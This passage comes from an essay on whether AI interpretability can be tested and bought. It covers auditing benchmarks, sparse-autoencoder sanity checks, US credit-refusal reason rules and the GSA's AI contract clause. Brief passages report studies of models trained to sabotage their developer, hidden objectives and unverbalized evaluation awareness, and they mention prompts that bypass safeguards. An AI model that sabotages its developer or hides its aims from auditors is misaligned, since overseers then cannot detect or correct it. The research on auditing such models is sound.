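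A success rate is also incomplete without a count of false alarms. In AuditBench, an investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an AI investigator identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and an auditor who catches 70 percent of saboteurs would catch all three about a third of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide their aims, which made them easier to catch than a model that does.

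### Faults that nobody planted

Buyers and regulators care about faults that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of these faults too, by checking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes.

For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values up to 11. After an AI investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had led Gemma to treat the inputs as a range, so an explanation that identified the names as the cause would have predicted the improvement.

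Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases from real conversations and turned the experiments into yes-or-no questions. The correct answer was yes if changing the input shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it shifted it by at most 15. They gave the questions to Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes with a tool for reading the model's internal activity and sometimes with only the text of the conversation.

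None of the three tools, which included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, improved Opus's predictions. They also didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google, and they still didn't help Opus after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how Opus used them. All three had worked in earlier searches for planted faults.

The researchers suggest this is because a planted fault often leaves something odd in the model's activity, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the conversation. The tools would show both the input names and the misread range, but almost never that one had caused the other. One tool's output included an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the change had mattered.

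Supporters of these tools often say the tools are better at suggesting possible causes than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

This experiment does not rule out that other methods would work better. The researchers did not let Opus alter the model's internals, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also chose questions that anyone with access to the model could answer by changing the input, whereas interpretability would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 represented some of its actions as transgressive seems to be such a case. The poor results on the easier questions are a reason for caution about the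 harder ones, where nobody can check the answer.

### Benchmarks for the tools themselves

Mechanistic researchers often make a narrower claim, that a particular part of a network does a particular job. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for such claims. Part of it covers circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. To test a circuit, an examiner keeps it intact and replaces the activity everywhere else with activity from a different question. The score is

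f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the one that fits the other question. N is the whole network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If f is 1, the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Mueller and colleagues average the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a perfect method scores zero.

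On Llama 3.1 8B, randomly chosen circuits scored 0.74. The best method overall scored 0.01 when the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and 0.22 on difficult school science questions. Experts can therefore tell a good circuit from a random one, at least on short tasks with a known answer.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether researchers have found where a model stores a concept, such as the carried digit in addition. The model adds 17 and 25, which requires carrying a one. An examiner then replaces what the researchers identified as the carry with the carry from 30 plus 47, which is zero. If they have found the right place, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Even in Llama 3.1 8B's best layer, the strongest method overall predicted the altered answers only 65 percent of the time, and in Gemma 2 2B it did so 35 percent of the time. For multiple-choice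 questions, it reached 99 percent on one concept.

Sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary neurons in this part. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using an updated version of the 2018 checks. They first created artificial activity from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced 71 percent of the variation in the activity but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

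They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. If the usual scores measured whether an autoencoder had found real features, these versions should have scored much worse than fully trained ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well people's words describe the features, as judged automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
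| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Reproducing the original activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |

A company could truthfully advertise an interpretability score of 0.87 for an autoencoder that had learned very little about the model. To judge that score, a buyer would need to compare it with the score of a partly random version of the autoencoder.

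The evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. *AxBench* (2025) found that simpler methods were better at steering, which means altering a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark had underrated autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose the features, autoencoders performed nearly as well as the benchmark's reference method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that other groups have also improved on the best methods in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, for instance by combining several methods. The tests can therefore measure some kinds of progress.

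### The dispute over whether the methods work

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that years of mechanistic research have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because it rests on a flawed assumption. They note that Google DeepMind decided in March 2025 to deprioritise sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's interpretability team later gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) proposed judging the research by measurable tasks tied to safety goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

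*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, answers several common objections. One is that faithful explanations of complex models must be too complex to use. Potts replied that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that any current tool works.

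Potts disputed another objection, that interpretability has not improved AI systems. His counterexamples went back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier. He also counted less formal analysis of how networks learn, which has guided many advances in their design. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to fund the interpretability research that improves their systems.

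Potts conceded much more on safety, where the benefit of interpretability is more likely to be separable from performance. He wrote that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer and that he had no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a mechanistic explanation. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

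Goodfire's later work on Ai2's Olmo is closer to the success story he wanted, because it traced harmful behaviour to particular training examples. But the newer tests mostly support his concession. Several of the negative results come from tests that worked, so sceptics go too far if they conclude that nobody can test an interpretation.

### What a requirement could ask for now

A regulator or large buyer could already write some claims about interpretability into a rule or contract, as long as it also specified the test.

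| Claim | Test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation depends on the model | Randomise the weights and see whether the explanation changes | An explanation can pass and still be wrong |
| A stated reason affected the output | Change that part of the input and run the model repeatedly | Some causes are not in the input |
| A component does a particular job | Replace its activity and check the predicted answer | Most results come from short tasks and small models |
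| An auditor can find planted faults | Give the auditor an unlabelled mix of faulty and sound models | Success may not carry over to natural faults |

Checking a stated reason is probably the most useful test for an ordinary buyer, because it does not require access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each full investigation. The examiner should change realistic cases that the seller has not seen, because artificial ones would let the seller use the same trick as Slack and colleagues.

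Testing whether an auditor meets a requirement to find planted faults takes more cases than most experiments have used. Suppose a contract demands a detection rate above 80 percent. An auditor whose true rate was exactly 80 percent would have about a 4 percent chance (0.8¹⁴) of finding 14 faults in a row, so a perfect score on 14 varied faults would be fairly strong evidence that the auditor meets the requirement. Similarly strong evidence of a rate above 90 percent would take a perfect score on 29 faults. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one in ten sound models, the auditor would also have to correctly clear 29 in a row.

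The contract would also have to say how the faults are planted. The best tool in AuditBench found 87 percent of the faults in the easiest group of models, but only 58 percent overall. Someone other than the auditor should choose the faults and keep them secret, especially if the auditor's income depends on passing.

Experts cannot yet test a general claim that a developer understands its model, or that the model has no hidden objective. Failing to find a hidden objective is weak evidence that there is none when the search often misses faults that researchers know are there. There is also no accepted test of what a model was aware of when it acted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a possible first step, using a model whose output contains a marker that reveals whether it takes itself to be under evaluation. Researchers can then check whether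 a tool recovers the same information from the model's internal activity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, it is still unresolved whether mechanistic explanations have an objectively correct answer.

A planted-fault requirement would reward whoever finds faults at the lowest cost, and on present evidence that would often be a company that tests the model only by talking to it. That would suit a buyer who wants a safer system, but a buyer who wants interpretability itself would have to add a requirement, for example that the auditor use access to the model's internals to find faults that conversation misses.

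## The US rule that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit

Since 1977, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they refused them credit. The rule covers automated decisions as well as human ones, which makes it the longest-running rule that requires companies to explain what a scoring model did. Applicants benefit from the reasons but take no part in the sale of the model from developer to lender. Because Congress made lenders liable for failing to give reasons, lenders have a motive to pay for explanations they might not otherwise want.

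### What the laws require

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to a statement of specific reasons (U.S. Code, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, 2021). Having to state reasons makes it harder for lenders to hide discrimination, and applicants may learn from the reasons what to improve.

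The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), writes and publishes with official comments. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must normally respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. For example, a lender that refused credit because of a car's age must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

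The rule comes close to requiring faithful explanations, but these can contain very little detail. A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The comments on the rule also advise that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

When a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose any credit score it used, name the credit bureau that supplied the report, and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy and to dispute errors. The lender must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Listing these factors does not by itself satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires reasons for the lender's decision, not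 just for the score.

### How a scorecard produces reasons

For decades, the standard credit model has been the scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Lenders often assign each factor a short standard phrase, called a reason code, to print on the notice. Regulation B lets lenders decide how to choose which reasons to give, but describes two acceptable methods. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

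Suppose a scorecard has five factors and a pass mark of 200, and an applicant scores 160.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 50 | 5 | 68 | 23 |
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 42 | 22 | 50 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 40 | 15 | 42 | 17 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 33 | 3 | 45 | 15 |
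| Income compared with debts | 40 | 36 | none | 41 | 1 |
| Total | 160 | 201 | | 246 | |

Both comparisons rank her card use first. If the lender gives only two reasons, the second is either the age of her oldest account or her missed payments, depending on which comparison the lender chose. Either notice would be lawful. If the lender gives four reasons, both comparisons produce the same four in a different order.

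Neither notice has to tell her what would have changed the decision. If the scorecard awards 60 points to people who use little of their card limits, she could reach exactly 200 by paying down her cards, but she will learn only that her card use was a problem.

### Models that do not add up points

A scorecard assigns points for each factor regardless of the others, so each factor's contribution is clear. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a network estimates a typical applicant's risk of default at 5 percent. Either heavy card use or a short credit history alone raises the estimate to 6 percent, but the two together raise it to 20 percent.

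Card use accounts for 1 percentage point of the increase if the lender counts it before the short history, and 14 points if the lender counts it after. SHAP, one of the explanation tools that Slack and colleagues fooled, averages the two orders and assigns 7.5 points to each factor. A notice based on SHAP would correctly list both factors, but the applicant wouldn't learn that the combination was the problem, or that fixing either one would lower her risk to 6 percent.

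Some companies have restricted their models to make reasons easier to produce. The credit bureau Equifax developed NeuroDecision, a neural network constrained so that it can return reason codes. A typical constraint is that a worse value on a factor can never improve the score, so an extra missed payment cannot help an applicant. This prevents absurd reasons, but it doesn't determine how to divide an effect that two factors produce together. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, kept the scorecard and used machine learning to help design it.

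### What lenders pay for

Lenders that want more complex models can buy tools to explain them. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study by the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford academics, evaluated tools from seven companies and several free ones. The project's supporters included the bank JPMorgan Chase (FinRegLab, 2023).

The sellers also compete over whose explanations are accurate. In a paper for lenders, Zest AI (2025), which sells underwriting models and a way to explain them, criticised rivals that recommend "interpretable" models and others that use "post hoc" methods. It warned that inferior methods can produce inaccurate notices and make it harder for a lender to comply with the law. Zest AI has an interest in this argument, but to make it, the company must expect some lenders to care whether reasons are accurate. The argument doesn't depend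 on the explanation improving the model's predictions. Most of Goodfire's customers, by contrast, were paying for discoveries, lower costs or better models.

The law has therefore created some paid demand for separable interpretability, but the size of that demand is hard to measure. A lender that buys from Zest AI gets both an explanation of each refusal and a model that may approve more good borrowers, so the price does not show how much the lender would pay for the explanations alone. The academic version of *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* describes transparency in lending as largely a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination and taking risks responsibly. Lenders may want less transparency if the law stops requiring them to pursue those ends.

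It is also unclear how much the duty slowed the adoption of complex models. Zest AI's *Fair Lending & Compliance* states that questions about explainability and fairness made lenders hesitate to use machine learning at scale. This is plausible, but Zest AI sells a remedy for those concerns, and its claim does not separate the effect of the duty to give reasons from that of discrimination law.

Card fraud detection offers a rough comparison. Card companies began using neural networks to detect fraudulent payments in the early 1990s, while credit scores mostly remained scorecards. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment does not usually have to send the customer a list of principal reasons. But this difference in rules cannot explain the whole gap, because fraud detection also involves far more data and patterns that change quickly, so a complex model probably helps more there.

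### Bank supervisors as a second source of demand

A bank's supervisors may want to understand its models even if no applicant complains. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. It called for independent experts to challenge each model, and for documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with the model could understand how it worked. It also called for banks to get evidence from vendors about how purchased models had been designed and tested. Banks therefore employed people whose job was to question models, which made them more demanding customers than most buyers of AI.

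On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

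The agencies mention interpretability once in the new guidance. They say a bank might use "interpretability measures" or compare a model with others when it is impractical to examine the theory behind it. They also accept that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, although a bank should still understand the model's design. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comments on such models. The agencies also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

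In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), covers credit decisions and lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a system's risk. It states that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and that AI does not change a bank's legal duties, but it creates no enforceable requirements.

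### The duty to give reasons in late 2026

The CFPB had tried to settle how the duty applies to AI with two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A footnote added that lenders using after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate them, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

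In the other circular, released in September 2023, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders could not choose from the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when none of them accurately described an AI model's decision. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably need to say more than "purchasing history".

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the circulars interpreted the law and did not create that duty. However, the withdrawals removed the clearest official statement that an explanation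 tool needs validation.

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself through two rules. One concerned small-business lending (KPMG, 2026). The other, which took effect on July 21, 2026, ended liability for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The CFPB adopted the second rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still contains the same instructions on giving reasons.

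| Rule or guidance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Right to specific reasons, from 1976 | In force |
| Regulation B's instructions on choosing reasons | In force |
| CFPB circulars on AI, 2022 and 2023 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Liability for disparate impact under Regulation B | Ended in July 2026; civil rights groups sued in October |
| SR 11-7 | Replaced in April 2026 by looser guidance |

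The end of disparate-impact liability may reduce demand for interpretability more than the loss of the circulars does. Lenders could previously be liable for a policy that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, even if they had not meant to discriminate. They therefore had a reason to find out why their models gave some groups lower scores, and to look for alternatives. The academic version of FinRegLab's study found that automated tools could find less discriminatory models. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought to reverse the changes. The lawsuit does not concern the duty to give reasons.

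### Does a readable model predict less well?

If readable models were as accurate as complex ones, lenders could meet the duty without giving up any profit. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that they often are when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised factors, as they do in lending. She reasoned that many different models usually predict a given outcome about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin also objected to adding explanations to a complex model afterwards, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be as complicated as the model.

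A competition in 2018 tested the argument on credit data. FICO, Google and several universities supplied records of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes. They asked entrants to build a complex model that predicted who would fall behind on payments, and then to explain it. Rudin and Radin describe in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) how a team from Duke decided that the data did not require a complex model and submitted a readable one. It sorted the factors into ten groups, estimated a risk from each group and combined the results. It was about as accurate as the complex models the team had tried. The judges chose another winner, but FICO gave the Duke team a separate award after its own evaluation.

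The result is strong evidence for that dataset, but FICO's data suited a simple model. Analysts had already reduced people's full credit histories to 23 factors, such as the number of months since the last missed payment. A complex model might gain more from the raw histories, or from records of every payment into and out of a bank account. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster and colleagues, 2022) found that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted defaults on American mortgages somewhat better than a standard statistical model. Rudin's team searched for the best readable model and Fuster's did not, so the mortgage finding does not refute hers.

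Small differences in accuracy can also be worth a lot to a large lender. If a complex model lowered losses on $10 billion of loans from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, the lender would save $10 million. It might reasonably prefer that model to a readable one even if a researcher would call the two equally accurate. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more effort and expertise to build, which would matter more to a small lender. Zest AI claims to explain complex models accurately. If it does, lenders would not have to choose between a complex model and one they can explain.

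Rudin also argues that a company charging for each prediction can lose its business if customers discover that a few simple rules work as well. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Her team found that a short set of rules based mainly on age and past offences was about as accurate. A developer may keep a readable model off the market because it would be too easy to copy, much as AI developers hide their models' written reasoning.

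Sellers of credit scores can avoid this problem by keeping their readable models secret, but that does not help the public. FICO tells consumers that payment history makes up about 35 percent of its score, but it does not publish the scorecards, so it can sell the results of a calculation it understands without letting anyone copy it. A rule requiring readable models would therefore not necessarily let applicants or researchers read them. Rudin suggested a milder requirement, that organisations introducing a complex model report how accurate a readable one would be. This would at least give lenders the information they need to question a vendor's price.

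### Who checks that the reasons are true?

An applicant can check whether the facts in a notice are true. If it mentions missed payments and she has never missed one, she can get her credit report and dispute the error. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes this kind of correction as part of the notices' purpose. But if she did miss a payment, she cannot tell whether it affected the decision. A lender could list four true facts about her that had little to do with the refusal, and she would see no reason to complain.

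The lender is in a much better position because it can change a factor and run the model again. In the earlier example, raising the applicant's points for card use to the average among applicants who just passed would lift her score from 160 to 182. She would still fail, but the change would confirm that the factor mattered. An examiner could repeat this for a sample of refused applicants with little effort. Regulation B does not require such a test, and lenders do not have to get their method for choosing reasons approved.

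Examiners have sometimes checked how lenders choose the reasons they give. In a special edition of its *Supervisory Highlights* in January 2025, the CFPB reported that it had directed some lenders to test and validate their methods for selecting reasons. These checks depend on which lenders an agency examines and how much its leaders care about the subject. The CFPB withdrew the circulars four months after that report.

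Private lawsuits are a weak substitute. Someone who sues can recover actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and legal costs. In a class action, however, the law caps punitive damages at $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a large bank sent misleading reasons to a million people, punitive damages would come to at most 50 cents each. Actual losses are also hard to prove, because a false reason doesn't change the lender's decision. The applicant would have to show that knowing the true reason could have helped her, for example by letting her correct an error or qualify elsewhere.

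The law allows applicants to obtain a lender's credit standards during a lawsuit, so an expert could investigate how the model reached its decision. But a lender is protected if it followed an official interpretation in good faith. A lender with a scorecard can use one of the two methods in Regulation B. A neural network does not give each factor its own score, so a lender using one must argue that its explanation tool produces substantially similar results. That argument is easier to dispute, which gives the lender more reason to buy a tool whose vendor will defend it.

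A missing notice is easy to prove, but proving that a stated reason is unfaithful to the model requires access to the model and someone able to test it. The duty has therefore given lenders a stronger incentive to supply reasons than to make sure they are true. A lender that expects no inspection has little reason to pay extra for a more faithful explanation, even though the law already requires accuracy.

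## The US government's contract clause for buying AI

A government can create demand for explanations by requiring interpretability in the contracts it signs as a customer, as well as by imposing duties on companies such as lenders. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US agencies buy through, drafted a standard clause for AI purchases. One paragraph required systems to summarise the steps between a request and an answer, so a very large buyer was asking for something that resembled interpretability.

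### Premiums, exclusions and advance commitments

The simplest way for a buyer to reward a quality that others ignore is to pay extra for it. Suppose a developer sells the same model to everyone and private customers pay nothing more for interpretability. The government's premium covers the cost if

g × r ≥ k,

where g is the government's share of the developer's sales, r is the premium on each sale to the government, and k is the added cost averaged over all sales.

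A hypothetical developer sells 10 million subscriptions a year at $200 each, and government agencies buy 4 percent of them. Making the model interpretable costs $20 million a year, or $2 per subscription. To cover the whole cost, the government would have to pay an extra $50 for each of its subscriptions, a premium of 25 percent. If it bought 40 percent of the subscriptions, it would have to pay an extra $5 for each.

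Research into a model's internals costs about the same however many customers use the results, so the developer would save little by restricting them to agencies. It might restrict them anyway, because an agency has no reason to pay $250 for something that everyone else gets for $200. Private customers would then gain nothing from the government's spending.

The government can refuse to buy AI products that aren't interpretable instead of paying more for those that are. The developer then compares the cost of interpretability with the profit it would lose. If each of the 400,000 government subscriptions earns $120 a year before that cost, together they earn $48 million a year, so spending $20 million to keep them is worthwhile even if the government pays no premium. But the threat works only if the government can carry it out. If no capable model meets the requirement, agencies have to grant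 exceptions or do without, and developers will probably expect exceptions.

Agencies have recently obtained very low prices for AI. Will reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026) that Anthropic's offer of Claude to the government for $1 per user would stay open until October 31. At that price, the 400,000 subscriptions in the example would bring in only $400,000, so losing them would hardly affect the developer's revenue. A developer that accepts such a price probably expects other benefits, such as full-price sales later, which the government could still threaten to withhold. But a buyer that uses its bargaining power to get a discount has less left to demand interpretability.

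A government can also make an advance market commitment, in which it promises to buy a set amount of a product that does not exist yet, at a set price, but only if someone develops one that meets its specification. A developer will invest if its chance of success multiplied by the profit from the promised purchases is greater than the cost of the research. For example, a promise worth $500 million in profit would justify spending up to $100 million on research with a one in five chance of success.

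Because the government pays only for results, it doesn't have to judge which research is promising, but it must be able to recognise success, and it must write the specification before anyone knows what a good product looks like. For example, if it had promised to buy any sparse autoencoder that did well on the usual tests, it might have had to pay for one of the partly random versions that Korznikov and colleagues built.

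### Counting opacity as a cost

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* that the government use several of these methods. It was concerned that AI might match human abilities before anyone could reliably understand it. Agencies would then have to choose between using powerful systems they did not understand and falling behind other countries.

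Its memo recommends that Congress pay for interpretability research through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments. Agencies could also act as buyers of first resort, the first customers for tools too new to attract others. The memo also recommends that agencies work with AI companies and interpretability researchers on weaknesses that security tests reveal. In ordinary purchases, it recommends that agencies prefer more interpretable systems, especially for high-stakes work. They could do this by treating a lack of understanding of how a system works as a cost when they compare offers.

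Suppose an agency can buy an opaque system for $10 million or an interpretable one that performs equally well for $11 million. A serious failure would cost $100 million. The agency estimates a 3 percent chance of such a failure with the opaque system and 1 percent with the interpretable one, because its staff could use the explanations to catch some faults in time. Including expected losses, the expected total cost is $13 million for the opaque system and $12 million for the interpretable one, so the agency should pay the extra $1 million.

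The calculation depends on someone using the explanations. If the agency has no staff who can interpret them, both systems have a 3 percent chance of failure, and the opaque one is the better purchase. The agency would therefore need to budget for experts as well as the system.

The government would also need to know which system is more interpretable. The Federation concedes that its preference requires a ranking and that defining one is "currently challenging". It suggests requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test their models, but doubts this would be enough to rank them. It also suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could develop standard measures, though it says this may be premature. It cites the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues as one starting point, but even a perfect score on that benchmark would not show how well anyone understands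 the product an agency wants to buy.

Without an accepted ranking, an official who added $2 million to one company's offer would struggle to defend the decision if that company challenged it. Officials might therefore leave out the adjustment or base it on something easy to count, such as the number of pages in a technical report.

Much of the memo's case for interpretability also rests on better performance. Its three main examples are correcting outdated facts in a model, removing memorised secrets, and blocking prompts that bypass its safeguards. An agency can test for all three directly and pay whichever vendor does best, whether or not that vendor used interpretability. The Federation also argues more broadly that officials need justified confidence before they rely on AI in high-stakes work, which is a better reason to pay for interpretability that does not improve performance.

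### The March draft

GSA set minimum terms for every vendor rather than adopting a preference of this kind, so a company that exceeded those terms would gain nothing under the clause itself. The draft it released in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was mainly about data. It would give the government ownership of whatever its staff entered into a system and whatever the system produced, bar vendors from training models on that material, and require them to use only American AI.

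One paragraph, on human oversight, applied to systems that used reasoning, retrieval or agentic processes (in which the system takes actions by itself) on the way to an answer. Such a system had to summarise its intermediate steps, including at least:

- the actions it took and the points at which it made a decision;
- which model it sent the request to, and why;
- how it retrieved information, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts.

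Agencies and vendors could renegotiate several other parts of the clause for individual orders, but not this one.

GSA would also have required vendors to provide, on request, existing commercial documents about a system's decision-making processes and logic. This sounds closer to interpretability, but because the requirement covered only existing documents, a developer that had never studied its model's internals would not have had to start.

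### The vendors' objections

After vendors objected to the March draft, GSA extended the comment period and published a substantially revised version in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The new draft covered only large language models that processed government data and excluded models embedded in common commercial products. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further concessions, including an exception for trade secrets in the documentation vendors had to provide. A developer could probably have used that exception to withhold much of what it knew about its model's internals.

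GSA also extended the clause's reach by making contractors pass its requirements on to everyone in the supply chain, including developers with no direct contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

The June draft evidently kept a duty to disclose intermediate steps, because contractors complained about it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that integrators could not compel developers to disclose as much as the draft required. Integrators, which build products on other companies' models, may know only what the developer's software reports to them, and a small integrator has little influence over a large developer.

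The economic incentive is also weaker when an agency buys through an integrator, because the developer receives only part of the price. If the integrator kept half of a $50 premium, the developer in the earlier example would receive $25 per government subscription, half of what it needed to cover its costs.

The most publicised objections were to other parts of the draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", which require models to be truthful and politically neutral. The Business Software Alliance wanted GSA to ask only for commercially reasonable efforts to follow those principles. It also wanted GSA to change the rules on passing requirements to suppliers.

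### What survived in the final clause

GSA released the final text of the clause in late September. The agency issued it as a deviation from its purchasing regulations, so it could take effect on October 19, before the formal rulemaking that will follow (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause does not cover models that contractors use only internally.

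The clause still requires vendors to summarise intermediate steps, but in a weaker form, judging by the wording quoted and described in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post about the clause. For agentic systems, vendors must provide a summary of intermediate actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers, but only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the vendor can make its best efforts to develop it and offer something else in the meantime.

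| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that contractors provide or use under GSA contracts | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Intermediate steps | Summary of actions, routing decisions with reasons, and sources with links and excerpts | Disclosure still required | Summary of the steps that an agentic system records |
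| Documentation | Existing commercial documents, on request | Exception for trade secrets | Includes documents and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles, on request |
| Suspension of a system | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing a system | Reasonable costs, if it broke the unbiased AI principles | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

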